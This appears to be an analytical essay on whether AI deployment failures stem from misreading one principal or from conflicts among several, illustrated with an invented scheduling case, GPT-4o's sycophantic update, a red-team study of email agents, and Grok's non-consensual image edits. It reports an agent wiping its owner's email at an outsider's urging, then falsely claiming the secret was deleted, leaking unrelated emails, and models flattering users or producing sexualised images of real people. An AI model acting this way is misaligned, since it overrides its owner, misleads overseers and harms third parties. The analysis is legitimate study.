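# Why most AI deployment failures can be fitted to both single-principal and multi-principal accounts

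## The two accounts and what each one claims

When people object to something an AI system did in ordinary use, they usually give one of two explanations. In the single-principal account, the system failed to do what the person it worked for wanted, because that person told it the wrong thing or because it misunderstood. In the multi-principal account, the system served several people whose wishes conflicted, so it could not satisfy them all. Fixing the first problem requires better instructions and better inference about what the person wants, while fixing the second requires a rule about whose wishes give way. Yet most incidents fit both accounts, and people who favour one can usually redescribe the other side's best examples to fit it.

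In an invented case, an office has an AI assistant that reads calendars and books meetings. Ruth, a manager, asks it to find an hour with Omar this week to go over the budget. The assistant infers from her calendar that she likes to keep her mornings clear, so it books Thursday at five. Omar picks up his daughter at half past five on Thursdays, so he finds someone else to do it, attends the meeting, and complains the next day.

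Perhaps the assistant misread Ruth. She wanted to go over the budget, but she also wants Omar to keep liking his job, and she would readily have given up a morning if anyone had mentioned the pickup. The assistant treated a habit as a firm preference and left out something Ruth cares about. A better picture of Ruth would solve the problem.

The assistant may instead have read Ruth correctly. In that case, she knows about the pickup, does her best work in the mornings, and thinks an occasional late meeting comes with the job, but Omar disagrees. Even if the assistant understood both of them perfectly, it would still have to book an hour that one of them minds. Nobody asked Ruth, and the two stories differ over what she would have said, so the booking and the complaint fit both.

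### Principals and affected parties

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose wishes it should follow. An affected party is anyone the system's action helps or harms, whether or not the system works for them. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, makes roughly the same distinction. Claude acts on behalf of its principals and should weigh their instructions, but for others in the conversation it should weigh only their interests. If Claude translates for someone, that person is a principal and the other speaker is not, though Claude should still care about the other speaker's wellbeing.

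The usual parties are the developer that trained the model, the company that deployed it in a product, the user who gives it tasks, and outsiders who never agreed to be involved. Companies that build assistants assume that more than one of these is a principal. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users when they conflict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on how autonomous systems fail, lists the developer, deploying organisation, operator and end user as parties who may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour. The existence of several principals does not show that conflict between them causes most failures, since they can want the same thing.

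Omar's status is less clear than Ruth's. If the firm bought the assistant for the whole staff, he is a principal too. If it is Ruth's personal assistant with access to his calendar, he is an outsider affected by its bookings. One could settle this by checking the firm's policy, but not by examining what happened on Thursday.

A deployment failure is an action by an AI system in real use that at least one principal or affected party objects to, with reasons. The definition is deliberately broad. No one has to be at fault, and the system does not have to malfunction. Omar's complaint still counts even though Ruth was satisfied with the meeting.

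### The single-principal account

On the single-principal account, a deployment failure is a gap between what one principal wanted and what the system was told, understood or tried to do. Its starting point is a definition of alignment that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, gave for an AI system A and its operator H: "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Here "operator" means whoever the system works for. (Anthropic uses the same word for a company that builds products on its models.)

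Christiano models an aligned AI on a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee it and not realise that H would mind. None of these mistakes makes the assistant misaligned, because the definition covers only its motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned, because it is trying to do what H wants and is mistaken about what that is. An aligned assistant would also try to judge when to ask H, weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and it could get that wrong too.

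The definition is narrower than the account of failures that people build on it. An assistant that honestly misjudged how Ruth would feel about the pickup counts as aligned under Christiano's definition, yet its booking was a deployment failure with a single-principal explanation. Christiano kept the definition narrow because he thought the problems a broader one would bring in were much less urgent and would probably need quite different techniques. He also called the definition extremely imprecise, and thought "what H wants" was an even more troublesome phrase than "trying". "What Ruth wants" might mean what she typed, or it might mean her considered intent, which is what she would want after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. The second reading makes the single-principal account much more flexible.

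The most useful breakdown of how the gap can open comes from the economic theory of delegation. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides delegation to an AI system into three steps: the principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the system, and the system turns them into actions. Ruth may never have considered how much she minds upsetting Omar, or she may have known and not said so. Or the assistant may have had all the information it needed and handled the calendar badly. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the second step with a man who tells his phone to "call Jon" at 11 p.m. on his way to a party. The phone wakes his boss instead of calling his brother, who is listed in his contacts as Jonathan. The man wanted one thing, and a system with more context would have done it, so a conflict of interest between the brother and the boss is not a plausible explanation for the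 mistake.

### The multi-principal account

On the multi-principal account, a deployment failure is a conflict between parties that no better reading of any one of them would remove. The vocabulary for it owes a good deal to Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, who classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, with the humans always counted first:

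- Single/single: Ruth alone uses one assistant.
- Single/multi: Ruth uses a scheduling assistant, an email assistant and a travel assistant, which have to work together.
- Multi/single: Ruth and Omar share one assistant.
- Multi/multi: Ruth and Omar each have an assistant, and the two systems negotiate over the calendar.

In this scheme, a "single human stakeholder" can also be an institution, provided it is well enough organised and internally aligned that an AI system can model it as a single human. Critch and Krueger leave open when that condition holds, which allows considerable latitude. If we treat the firm as one stakeholder, the quarrel between Ruth and Omar becomes a question about what the firm wants.

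Critch and Krueger also argue that single/single situations tend not to last. Once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of control, its creators may disagree over how to use it, and others will copy it. Critch goes further in the essay *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety*. He grants that progress on alignment, which usually concerns one human stakeholder and one system, is a good first step, but calls it "inadequate for ensuring existential safety". Both works are about preventing human extinction. Someone who explains everyday incidents as conflicts between principals can borrow their scheme, but needs evidence about those incidents from other sources.

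A little notation makes the contrast exact. In the single-principal picture each available action $a$ has a value $u(a)$ for the one principal, and the system should choose the action with the highest value. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the multi-principal version as

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(a),$$

where $U_i(a)$ is the value of the action to person $i$ and $w_i$ is that person's weight, meaning how much their wishes count in what the system does. (They add constraints for rules about authority and privacy.) Suppose that the Thursday slot is worth 10 to Ruth and 2 to Omar, and that Wednesday at nine is worth 4 to Ruth and 9 to Omar. With equal weights Wednesday wins, 13 to 12. If Ruth's wishes count double, Thursday wins, 22 to 17. Learning more about either person does not help here, because the numbers are already right and the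 disagreement is about the weights.

Suppose instead that the 10 was a mistake, and that Thursday is worth only 3 to Ruth once she hears about the pickup. The assistant made the same booking as before, but Wednesday is now better than Thursday on Ruth's values alone, so nobody has to decide how much weight to give Omar.

A failure can involve several people without any conflict between them. Yang and colleagues tested this on something close to the office case. They had AI models schedule meetings for simulated office workers who each had their own availability, then reran the task with the same people and constraints, but with one organiser who spoke for everyone and answered from their calendars. With the single organiser, success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher for the four models compared. GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 94.4% in the version where participants gave their availability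 at the start. So a workable time existed in nearly all of those cases, and the model often missed it when it had to keep track of separate people. This difficulty comes from having several principals, but better information handling would remove it, so it is closer to a misreading than to a conflict.

In a separate task, competing requests did cause errors of their own. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out instructions correctly 86% of the time when users' requests were compatible and 62% when they clashed. But the experimenters had fixed in advance whose instructions took priority, so the models were failing to apply a known ranking. The task did not test the harder kind of conflict, in which the parties dispute the ranking itself.

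### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit's main distinction, between direct and social alignment, is close to the one between the two accounts. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's broader goals, taking into account everyone it affects. Only social alignment accounts for externalities, the economists' term for effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them. Korinek and Balwit place Christiano's definition mostly under direct alignment, since H could want something that harms many people.

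Whether Korinek and Balwit class a failure as one of direct or social alignment can depend solely on the operator's attitude. In two of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and the system increases political polarisation. In one, Mark finds out and does not change course, and they class the case as a failure of social alignment. In the other, he is dismayed, and they class it as a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and its effects on the public are the same in both. In a real case, investigators would have to learn the operator's attitude from the operator, who would have an interest in seeming dismayed.

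Korinek and Balwit point out that direct and social alignment would coincide if the operator were a perfect altruist who valued everyone else's welfare as highly as his own, because any harm to others would then also be a failure to give him what he wanted. Few operators are like that, but a weaker version of the assumption is often plausible, and it is the one that made the office case look like a misreading of Ruth. Christiano and Critch argued in 2021 over how far harms to others can be explained this way.

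Society also can't always be treated as one large principal. People may agree that option A is better than both B and C and still disagree over how to rank B against C. Korinek and Balwit therefore require only that a socially aligned system respect the rankings on which people generally agree. The multi-principal account is most persuasive where there is no such agreement, because a closer study of what society wants would not reveal a shared ranking.

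LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, declines to choose between the accounts. Misalignment can arise along three axes: objectives (does the system's formal goal capture the true one?), information (can people observe and check what it does?) and principals (whose interests does it serve?). Each can go wrong by itself, but in deployed systems they tend to go wrong together. LaCroix calls this "analytical separability, not empirical independence".

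Predictive policing is LaCroix's running example. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software learns from arrest records, which reflect where police have been as much as where crime occurs. It sends more officers to neighbourhoods that already had many, they make more arrests, and the new records confirm the forecast. The objective is badly chosen, the bias is hard to see from outside, and the residents it harms have the least power to correct it. One can accurately describe this as a police department not getting the crime reduction it wanted, or as a department and a neighbourhood having opposed interests.

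I think LaCroix is right about the entanglement, but it doesn't make the question of cause idle.

One can still ask which single change would have ended the objection. The objective was at fault if accurate crime data would have satisfied the residents, but not if they would have objected to that many patrols anyway. LaCroix also uses "principal" more broadly than the definition above, to include anyone the system affects. Every harm to an outsider is then a conflict among principals by definition, so the multi-principal account fits without any evidence. Treating every institution as one stakeholder likewise makes the single-principal account fit without evidence.

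### Cause, frequency and research priority

These arguments often mix three questions: what caused a particular incident, which kind of cause is more common, and which research should come first. The dispute between the two accounts is about the first two. Answering one question does not answer the others. For example, Ruth's firm might find that misreadings cause nine in ten complaints about its assistant, but Omar's complaint could still have a different cause.

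Each side makes confident claims about how common its kind of failure is. LaCroix holds that failures in large general-purpose models often show up as conflicts among legitimate values, and expects such conflicts to grow as systems spread to more uses and more kinds of people. Anthropic writes that most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI result from models with harmful values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to act well on the values and knowledge they have. Neither claim is based on a count of incidents. The two may also be compatible, since Anthropic expects the same wisdom to cover disputes between a deploying company and its users. If a model handled such a conflict badly, one person could count it as a lack of wisdom and another as a clash of values.

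Research priority also depends on other things, such as how bad the worst outcomes are and whether someone else will do the work anyway. Critch scored research areas out of ten for how much they help with existential safety. He gave 1 to preference learning, which trains systems to infer what a person wants, and expected it not to be neglected at all by 2030. He gave 7 to computational social choice, the study of procedures for combining many people's preferences into one decision. But he gave 8 to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which he classes as single/single. Someone could accept all of these scores and still believe that the assistant simply misread Ruth.

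## Three incidents explained both ways

Ruth and Omar are invented, so nobody can look up what Ruth would have said about the pickup. Real incidents leave behind chat logs, company statements and regulators' letters, but in three well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 these don't show which account is right. Each time, the two accounts differ over what one of the parties really wanted, or would have wanted after some thought, and the public record doesn't settle this.

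### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

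The flattery came from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and several other changes had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

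For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins on the main signal alone, and it still wins, 7 to 6.75, if the thumbs signal makes up a quarter of the total. At 40%, the flattering answer wins, 7.2 to 6.4, and training starts to push the model towards flattery although neither answer has changed.

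Before OpenAI released the new model, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the model based on the users' reaction and later called that the wrong decision.

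OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, had given two explanations. The first was that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second was that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI did not present these as competing explanations, but the first fits a single-principal account and the second a multi-principal one.

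The single-principal reading follows from the point about short-term feedback. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT they plan to quit their job and open a café, and it calls the plan brilliant. They click thumbs-up, and six months later they wish it had asked about the rent. They wanted good advice, but the click recorded how the answer felt. OpenAI's promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction addresses this kind of mistake. This reading assumes that nearly all users would have preferred the franker model once they saw where the flattery led.

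The multi-principal reading starts from the point about 500 million people. Some people want a cheerleader and others want a critic, so a shared default will disappoint somebody, however well OpenAI understands each of them. On this reading, the remedies are to offer a choice of personalities and to find some way of gathering the public's views on the default, and OpenAI promised work on both. The reading assumes that users would still differ after reflection, so that some would want the cheerleader even after the café had failed. It also depends on everyone sharing one default. Once each user can choose a personality, nobody has to compromise, and the problem becomes many separate single-principal problems.

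OpenAI and its users may also have been in conflict. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but the people who tried the update liked it. If they would have kept liking it, they and OpenAI wanted different things from the model, but if they would have tired of it, OpenAI had foreseen what they would come to want. OpenAI's two statements don't include how the trial users felt a month later, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so those users could hardly have formed a long-term view of it.

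GPT-4o's later history offers some evidence on whether such preferences last. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, restored it within days after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o to keep it, which shows that some people liked GPT-4o's manner enough to defend it for half a year. They were not asking for the flattering April update, which had already been gone for more than three months when OpenAI first removed the model.

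Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% the model's style and response quality, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons. The percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked its sorting with one human coder on 200 posts.

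*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) also covers the first protest, using human coders to classify 1,482 English-language posts made by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%). Both samples consist of people who cared enough to post under a campaign's hashtag. Wu's 6,270 accounts equal about one for every 80,000 weekly users OpenAI reported in April 2025, and neither study shows how many of the other users were glad to see the model go.

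The campaign fits the multi-principal account without reinterpretation, since many users wanted GPT-4o, OpenAI wanted to retire it, and they still disagreed after months of argument. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. Many of the campaigners valued it for how well it responded to them.

The single-principal reply is that people can be attached to a product without wanting, on reflection, to be attached to it. OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among the improvements in GPT-5. The campaigners may also have been wrong about what they missed. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and had an automated judge score the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10. Average empathy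 scores ranged from 8.73 to 8.83, with no significant difference between the models. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis, with GPT-5-mini averaging 9.20 to GPT-4o's 8.41. They were worse at holding back from advice best left to professionals, where the average fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

If the automated judge is right, people who said the newer models had lost their empathy misdescribed the change, which fits the single-principal account. But the measured change is a trade-off between catching more crises and giving riskier advice, and well-informed people could disagree about that too. The study tested GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in August, and an automated judge may miss what users felt.

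### The agent that wiped its own email

The GPT-4o dispute involved hundreds of millions of people, most of whom left no record of what they wanted. In an incident from early 2026, only two people made requests of the system, and the researchers kept the whole conversation.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of AI agents set up with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a command line. Each agent ran around the clock on its own isolated virtual machine and had an owner who controlled its settings. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents by email and on Discord, and the organisers encouraged them to try to break the agents. In the first case study, the agent was Ash, its owner was Chris, and a researcher called Natalie played the outsider.

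Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash agreed within limits. It soon revealed the secret's existence, but not its content, by posting in a public Discord channel while stating that it would reply only by email. Natalie then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for this and offered some half-hearted alternatives. Natalie kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and confirmed when Ash asked her to.

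The reset wiped the email set-up on Ash's machine, and Ash lost access to its mail. Chris, who had to reinstall everything by hand, wrote, "You broke my toy." The reset also failed to protect the secret. Ash reported that it had deleted the password, but Chris could still see the email when he opened the mailbox on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues first explain this as a failure of common sense. Ash could have asked Natalie to change her password, which would have made the old email harmless with almost no inconvenience to anyone. They compare the mistake to the frame problem, a classic difficulty in AI of working out what an action will change and what it will leave alone. Ash carried out the reset without considering that its owner would also lose the use of the email. On this reading, the failure is a gap between what Chris wanted, which obviously included working email,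 and what Ash understood about its own action.

They then describe Ash as caught between obeying its owner and keeping an outsider's secret. Chris could reasonably expect to know what was in his own agent's mailbox, while Natalie had asked the agent not to talk about it. An agent with perfect common sense would still have had to decide whether to tell him. But Shapira and colleagues write that the case "does not establish the presence of a value conflict" and is merely consistent with a possible tension between secrecy and obedience.

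The log contains evidence for both explanations. Ash called the reset nuclear and asked for confirmation before running it, which suggests it had some idea of the damage. But it asked Natalie, who had nothing to lose, when it should have asked Chris. The next day Ash posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that the episode confirmed it would refuse harmful requests "even from authority figures". That sounds like a conflict of loyalties, but Ash had just reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox, so its account of its own conduct is weak evidence.

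The outcome is harder to explain as a conflict between Chris and Natalie. If they had wanted incompatible things, we would expect at least one of them to come out ahead, but Chris lost his email and Natalie's password stayed where it was. Changing the password was an available option that every party would have preferred. Chris's recorded complaint was about the broken email, and he did not object to having information kept from him.

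Shapira and colleagues' more general explanation for many of the failures they saw is that the agents had no "stakeholder model", meaning no reliable way to track whom they served, who else was involved and what they owed to each. The agents therefore tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. Ash's behaviour elsewhere in the study supports this. When another outsider told it that time was running out, it gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Since Ash handed over other people's correspondence on request, it probably did not wipe its email out of a strong commitment to secrecy.

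Even so, this explanation fits both accounts. If Ash lost track of whom it worked for, it misunderstood its job, which is the single-principal explanation. But it could lose track only because more than one person was giving it instructions, which supporters of the multi-principal account can cite. Yang and colleagues' scheduling experiment is ambiguous in the same way.

Which reading is right depends on how Natalie would have responded to the offer of a new password. If she would have accepted it, a more sensible agent could have satisfied both her and Chris, and there was no conflict to resolve. The multi-principal reading holds only if she would have insisted that the email disappear, whatever the consequences for Chris. Ash never made the offer, and because Natalie was a researcher testing the agent with a fictional password, there may be no fact about how much the secret mattered to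 her.

### Grok and other people's photographs

The third incident looks like a conflict from the start, because one person asked for the picture and another person was in it. Shortly before Christmas 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, gained an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on the platform. Some used it to digitally undress people without their consent, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP.

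The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by Google's Gemini model. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) says that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in late 2025 and early 2026.

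On 2 January France accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" content. A week later xAI, Grok's developer, limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, but Fortune (2026) reported that experts, regulators and victims did not consider this a solution. On 12 January Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. Two days later X announced that it had blocked everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to the German broadcaster DW.

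A single-principal account must first specify the principal. If it is the person who typed the request, there is nothing to explain, because they asked for a picture and Grok made it. Under Christiano's definition, with that person as H, Grok was trying to do what H wanted and succeeded. One could argue that the person, on reflection, would not have wanted the picture, but the company is the more natural choice of principal.

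Musk gave this reading himself in a statement quoted by TechRadar. He said that Grok makes images only when users ask and refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts leads to something unexpected, the company fixes the bug at once. X also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026). On this reading, the company wanted Grok to refuse, and some users got round the refusals.

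There is evidence that the company did want to prevent sexualised images of children. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that the images appeared to break Grok's acceptable use policy, which prohibits sexualising children. The hacking explanation is less convincing. Researchers told CP24 that fully nude images were rare and that the main problem was Grok complying when users asked it to put minors in underwear or provocative poses. Missing information can't explain everything either. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented.

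None of this rules out a single-principal explanation, but it changes where the fault lies. In Korinek and Balwit's three steps, the company would have known what it wanted and failed to build a system that did it. The evidence that it knew what it wanted is weaker for pictures of adults, since the rule Bloomberg cites is about children. The company's first restriction also left the tool available to paying customers. That may have been a stopgap, because subscribers are easier to identify if they misuse it, or the company may have been content for Grok to keep editing pictures of adults as long as somebody was accountable.

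On the multi-principal reading, a user wanted a picture and the person in it did not want it to exist, and understanding either of them better would not have resolved the conflict. The person in the picture was an affected party with no say over what Grok did. The two wishes need not count equally. A law can require the user's wish to give way, which sets its weight in the weighted sum to zero. Britain already prohibits sharing intimate images of people without their consent, and an EU ban on AI systems that undress people without their consent came into force in December 2026.

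The users and the people in the pictures clearly wanted different things. Whether that caused the failure depends on what xAI wanted when the button appeared. If xAI had already decided that Grok should refuse such requests, it had resolved the conflict in favour of the people in the pictures, and Grok failed to carry out the decision. If xAI was content to let users decide until governments objected, Grok did what the company had built it to do, and the conflict with the people in the pictures was there from the beginning.

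Musk's statement is poor evidence on this, since by mid-January he had good reason to describe the edits as unintended. Ofcom may have better evidence, because it has used its legal powers to examine how X assessed the risk of illegal content on its platform. In October 2026 Ofcom said that it had gathered its evidence and would determine whether X had complied with its duties. Even a finding against X might not settle the cause, because a company can break its duties by neglecting a risk it would have wanted to avoid or by accepting one it knew about.

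### What the word "most" rests on

Three incidents cannot show that most deployment failures fit both accounts, and these three are not a representative sample. Two became famous because many people objected, so they probably involved several parties with different wishes. The third comes from a study designed to provoke failures, and Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate how often agents fail. Small everyday mistakes rarely make the news, and some of them, like the misdirected phone call in Korinek and Balwit's example, fit only one account well.

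The claim therefore rests on argument and cases rather than a count of incidents. The argument is that each account depends on what people would have wanted if they had known more or thought longer, while incident records mostly contain what they typed, clicked and complained about. Each side can fill that gap with the answer it needs. A proper count would take a random sample of complaints and ask people from both sides to try to explain each one. Until somebody does that, it is safer to say "most" of the failures people argue about in public than of all failures.

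In each row of the table, the two assumptions are opposite answers to one question.

| Incident | Single-principal reading | What it assumes | Multi-principal reading | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Thumbs-up clicks recorded what pleased users at the time and missed what they wanted | On reflection, nearly all users would have preferred the franker model | Users wanted different things from one shared default | Even on reflection, some users would have preferred the flattering model |
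| Ash's email reset, early 2026 | The agent did not understand what the reset would do to its owner | Natalie would have accepted a new password | The agent had to choose between its owner and an outsider | Natalie would have insisted on deletion, whatever it cost Chris |
| Grok's image edits, December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok failed to refuse requests that its developer wanted it to refuse | xAI wanted Grok to refuse these edits from the start | Grok served users at the expense of the people in the pictures | xAI was content to allow these edits until others objected |

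## How an extra assumption rescues an account, and what it costs

Each reading of the three incidents depends on an assumption about what somebody wanted that nobody has yet checked. Astronomers and physicists have often saved a theory in the same way, by changing an accompanying assumption when an observation contradicted the theory. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about when this is legitimate. Their work explains why people can nearly always save an account, and gives a way to calculate how much the extra assumption weakens it.

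### Why a failed prediction doesn't show which belief is wrong

Suppose you believe that coffee makes people alert, and you test this with a game. Coffee makes some players jittery, so on average people play worse after drinking it. Robinson, Williams and colleagues use a similar example in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* to ask what it takes to refute a theory. Many people would keep the belief about coffee and blame the game. The result contradicts two claims taken together, that coffee makes people alert and that alert people do better at this game, but it doesn't show which of them is false.

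The French physicist Pierre Duhem made the general argument in the early twentieth century. Every account has a core claim, the part its holders will not give up when a case goes against it. The core claim alone predicts nothing about a particular case. To get a prediction, one has to add auxiliary assumptions, which are further assumptions separate from the core claim. If the prediction then fails, at least one of these beliefs is false, but logic alone cannot settle which. With $C$ for the core claim, $A$ for the auxiliary assumption and $O$ for the predicted observation, the argument runs:

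$$\text{if } C \text{ and } A \text{, then } O; \qquad \text{not } O; \qquad \text{therefore not both } C \text{ and } A.$$

In the office case, $C$ is the single-principal claim that a booking goes wrong only when the assistant misses something Ruth wants. $A$ is the assumption that the Thursday meeting gave Ruth everything she cares about. Together they predict that nobody will have grounds to object, but Omar objects. Someone who favours the single-principal account can keep $C$ and replace $A$ with the assumption that Ruth cares about Omar's Thursdays. This is recasting, which means changing an auxiliary assumption to redescribe a case that seems to favour the rival account so that it fits one's own.

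Duhem's examples came from physics. In one, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. If light were a stream of particles, it should have travelled faster in water, and if it were a wave, faster in air. It travelled faster in air. But the prediction for particles also depended on assumptions about how water acts on them, and Duhem thought physicists who cared enough could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result. He concluded that no single experiment can decide between two theories.

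In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call the result the Duhem–Quine thesis. According to Quine, we can hold on to any belief "come what may" if we change enough of the others. If we believe there are brick houses on Elm Street but see none, we could decide that we are on the wrong street or hallucinating.

### Being able to keep an account and having reason to

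People can always keep a belief, but that doesn't make it reasonable. Laudan (1990), in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argues that many writers who draw sceptical conclusions from Quine have overlooked this difference. For Laudan, it is reasonable to keep a theory only if the reasons for it, including its new assumptions, are at least as strong as the reasons for its known rivals. (He doubts that Quine would have denied this if someone had put it to him directly. Quine himself thought that many possible rescues were ridiculous.)

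The easiest way to rescue an account is to drop an assumption without replacing it. Suppose a defender of the single-principal account no longer assumes anything about Ruth's preferences. The account is now consistent with Omar's complaint, but it would be equally consistent with his delight, and it gives no reason to expect either. It also loses earlier support. If the assumption that Ruth likes free mornings had explained why she accepted the last twenty bookings, those bookings no longer count in the account's favour.

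A more ambitious way to rescue a theory is to replace the old assumption with one that implies what people observed. Laudan points out that nobody has shown that a suitable replacement always exists. Even when one does, the theory's defenders still have to show that the repaired theory is better than a rival that doesn't need the repair.

Laudan also separates two claims that people often confuse. The weaker claim is that any theory has at least one rival that the evidence supports equally well, and the stronger is that the evidence supports all its rivals equally well. Even if the evidence supported both accounts of deployment failures equally well, that would be an instance of the weaker claim, and it would not follow that any story about an incident is as good as any other.

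### Rescues that predict something new

After the discovery of Uranus in 1781, astronomers found irregularities in its orbit that Newton's theory of gravity seemed unable to explain. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams calculated that the pull of an unseen planet would account for them, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it does not exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet (Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*).

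Both proposals were attempts to save Newton's theory, and at the time neither was clearly better. Both gave astronomers something to look for. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, judged a rescue by whether it led to new predictions. He described a scientific programme as a "hard core" of claims inside a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which scientists adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if each adjustment predicts something the previous version did not and at least some of these predictions come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only account for the failures.

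Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A follower of Newton suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling it. When no telescope finds the small planet, he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, and he sends a satellite to detect the cloud. If the satellite finds it, everyone hails a triumph for Newton, although the follower has changed his assumptions twice. Lakatos accepted these changes because each led to a new observation that could have gone either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Marxism as his example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, and they explained afterwards why it had happened in Russia.

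The assumption that Ruth would have cared about the pickup can be either kind of rescue. It predicts that she will offer to move next week's meeting once somebody tells her about the pickup. If she does, the assumption gains some support. If she doesn't, a defender can still say that she would have cared after thinking about it for longer, but this only repairs the account unless the defender can name something she would then do differently.

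One weakness of Lakatos's test is that it sets no deadline. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's is about 35.5, and the usual defence was that chemists had not yet purified their samples properly. After decades of work, the Belgian chemist Stas gave up in 1860 and concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation. But after 1910 Rutherford's school showed that atoms can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Chlorine was a mixture after all, though no chemical method could have separated it. Anyone who had dismissed the impurity assumption as a mere repair was wrong, but it took about a century to find out.

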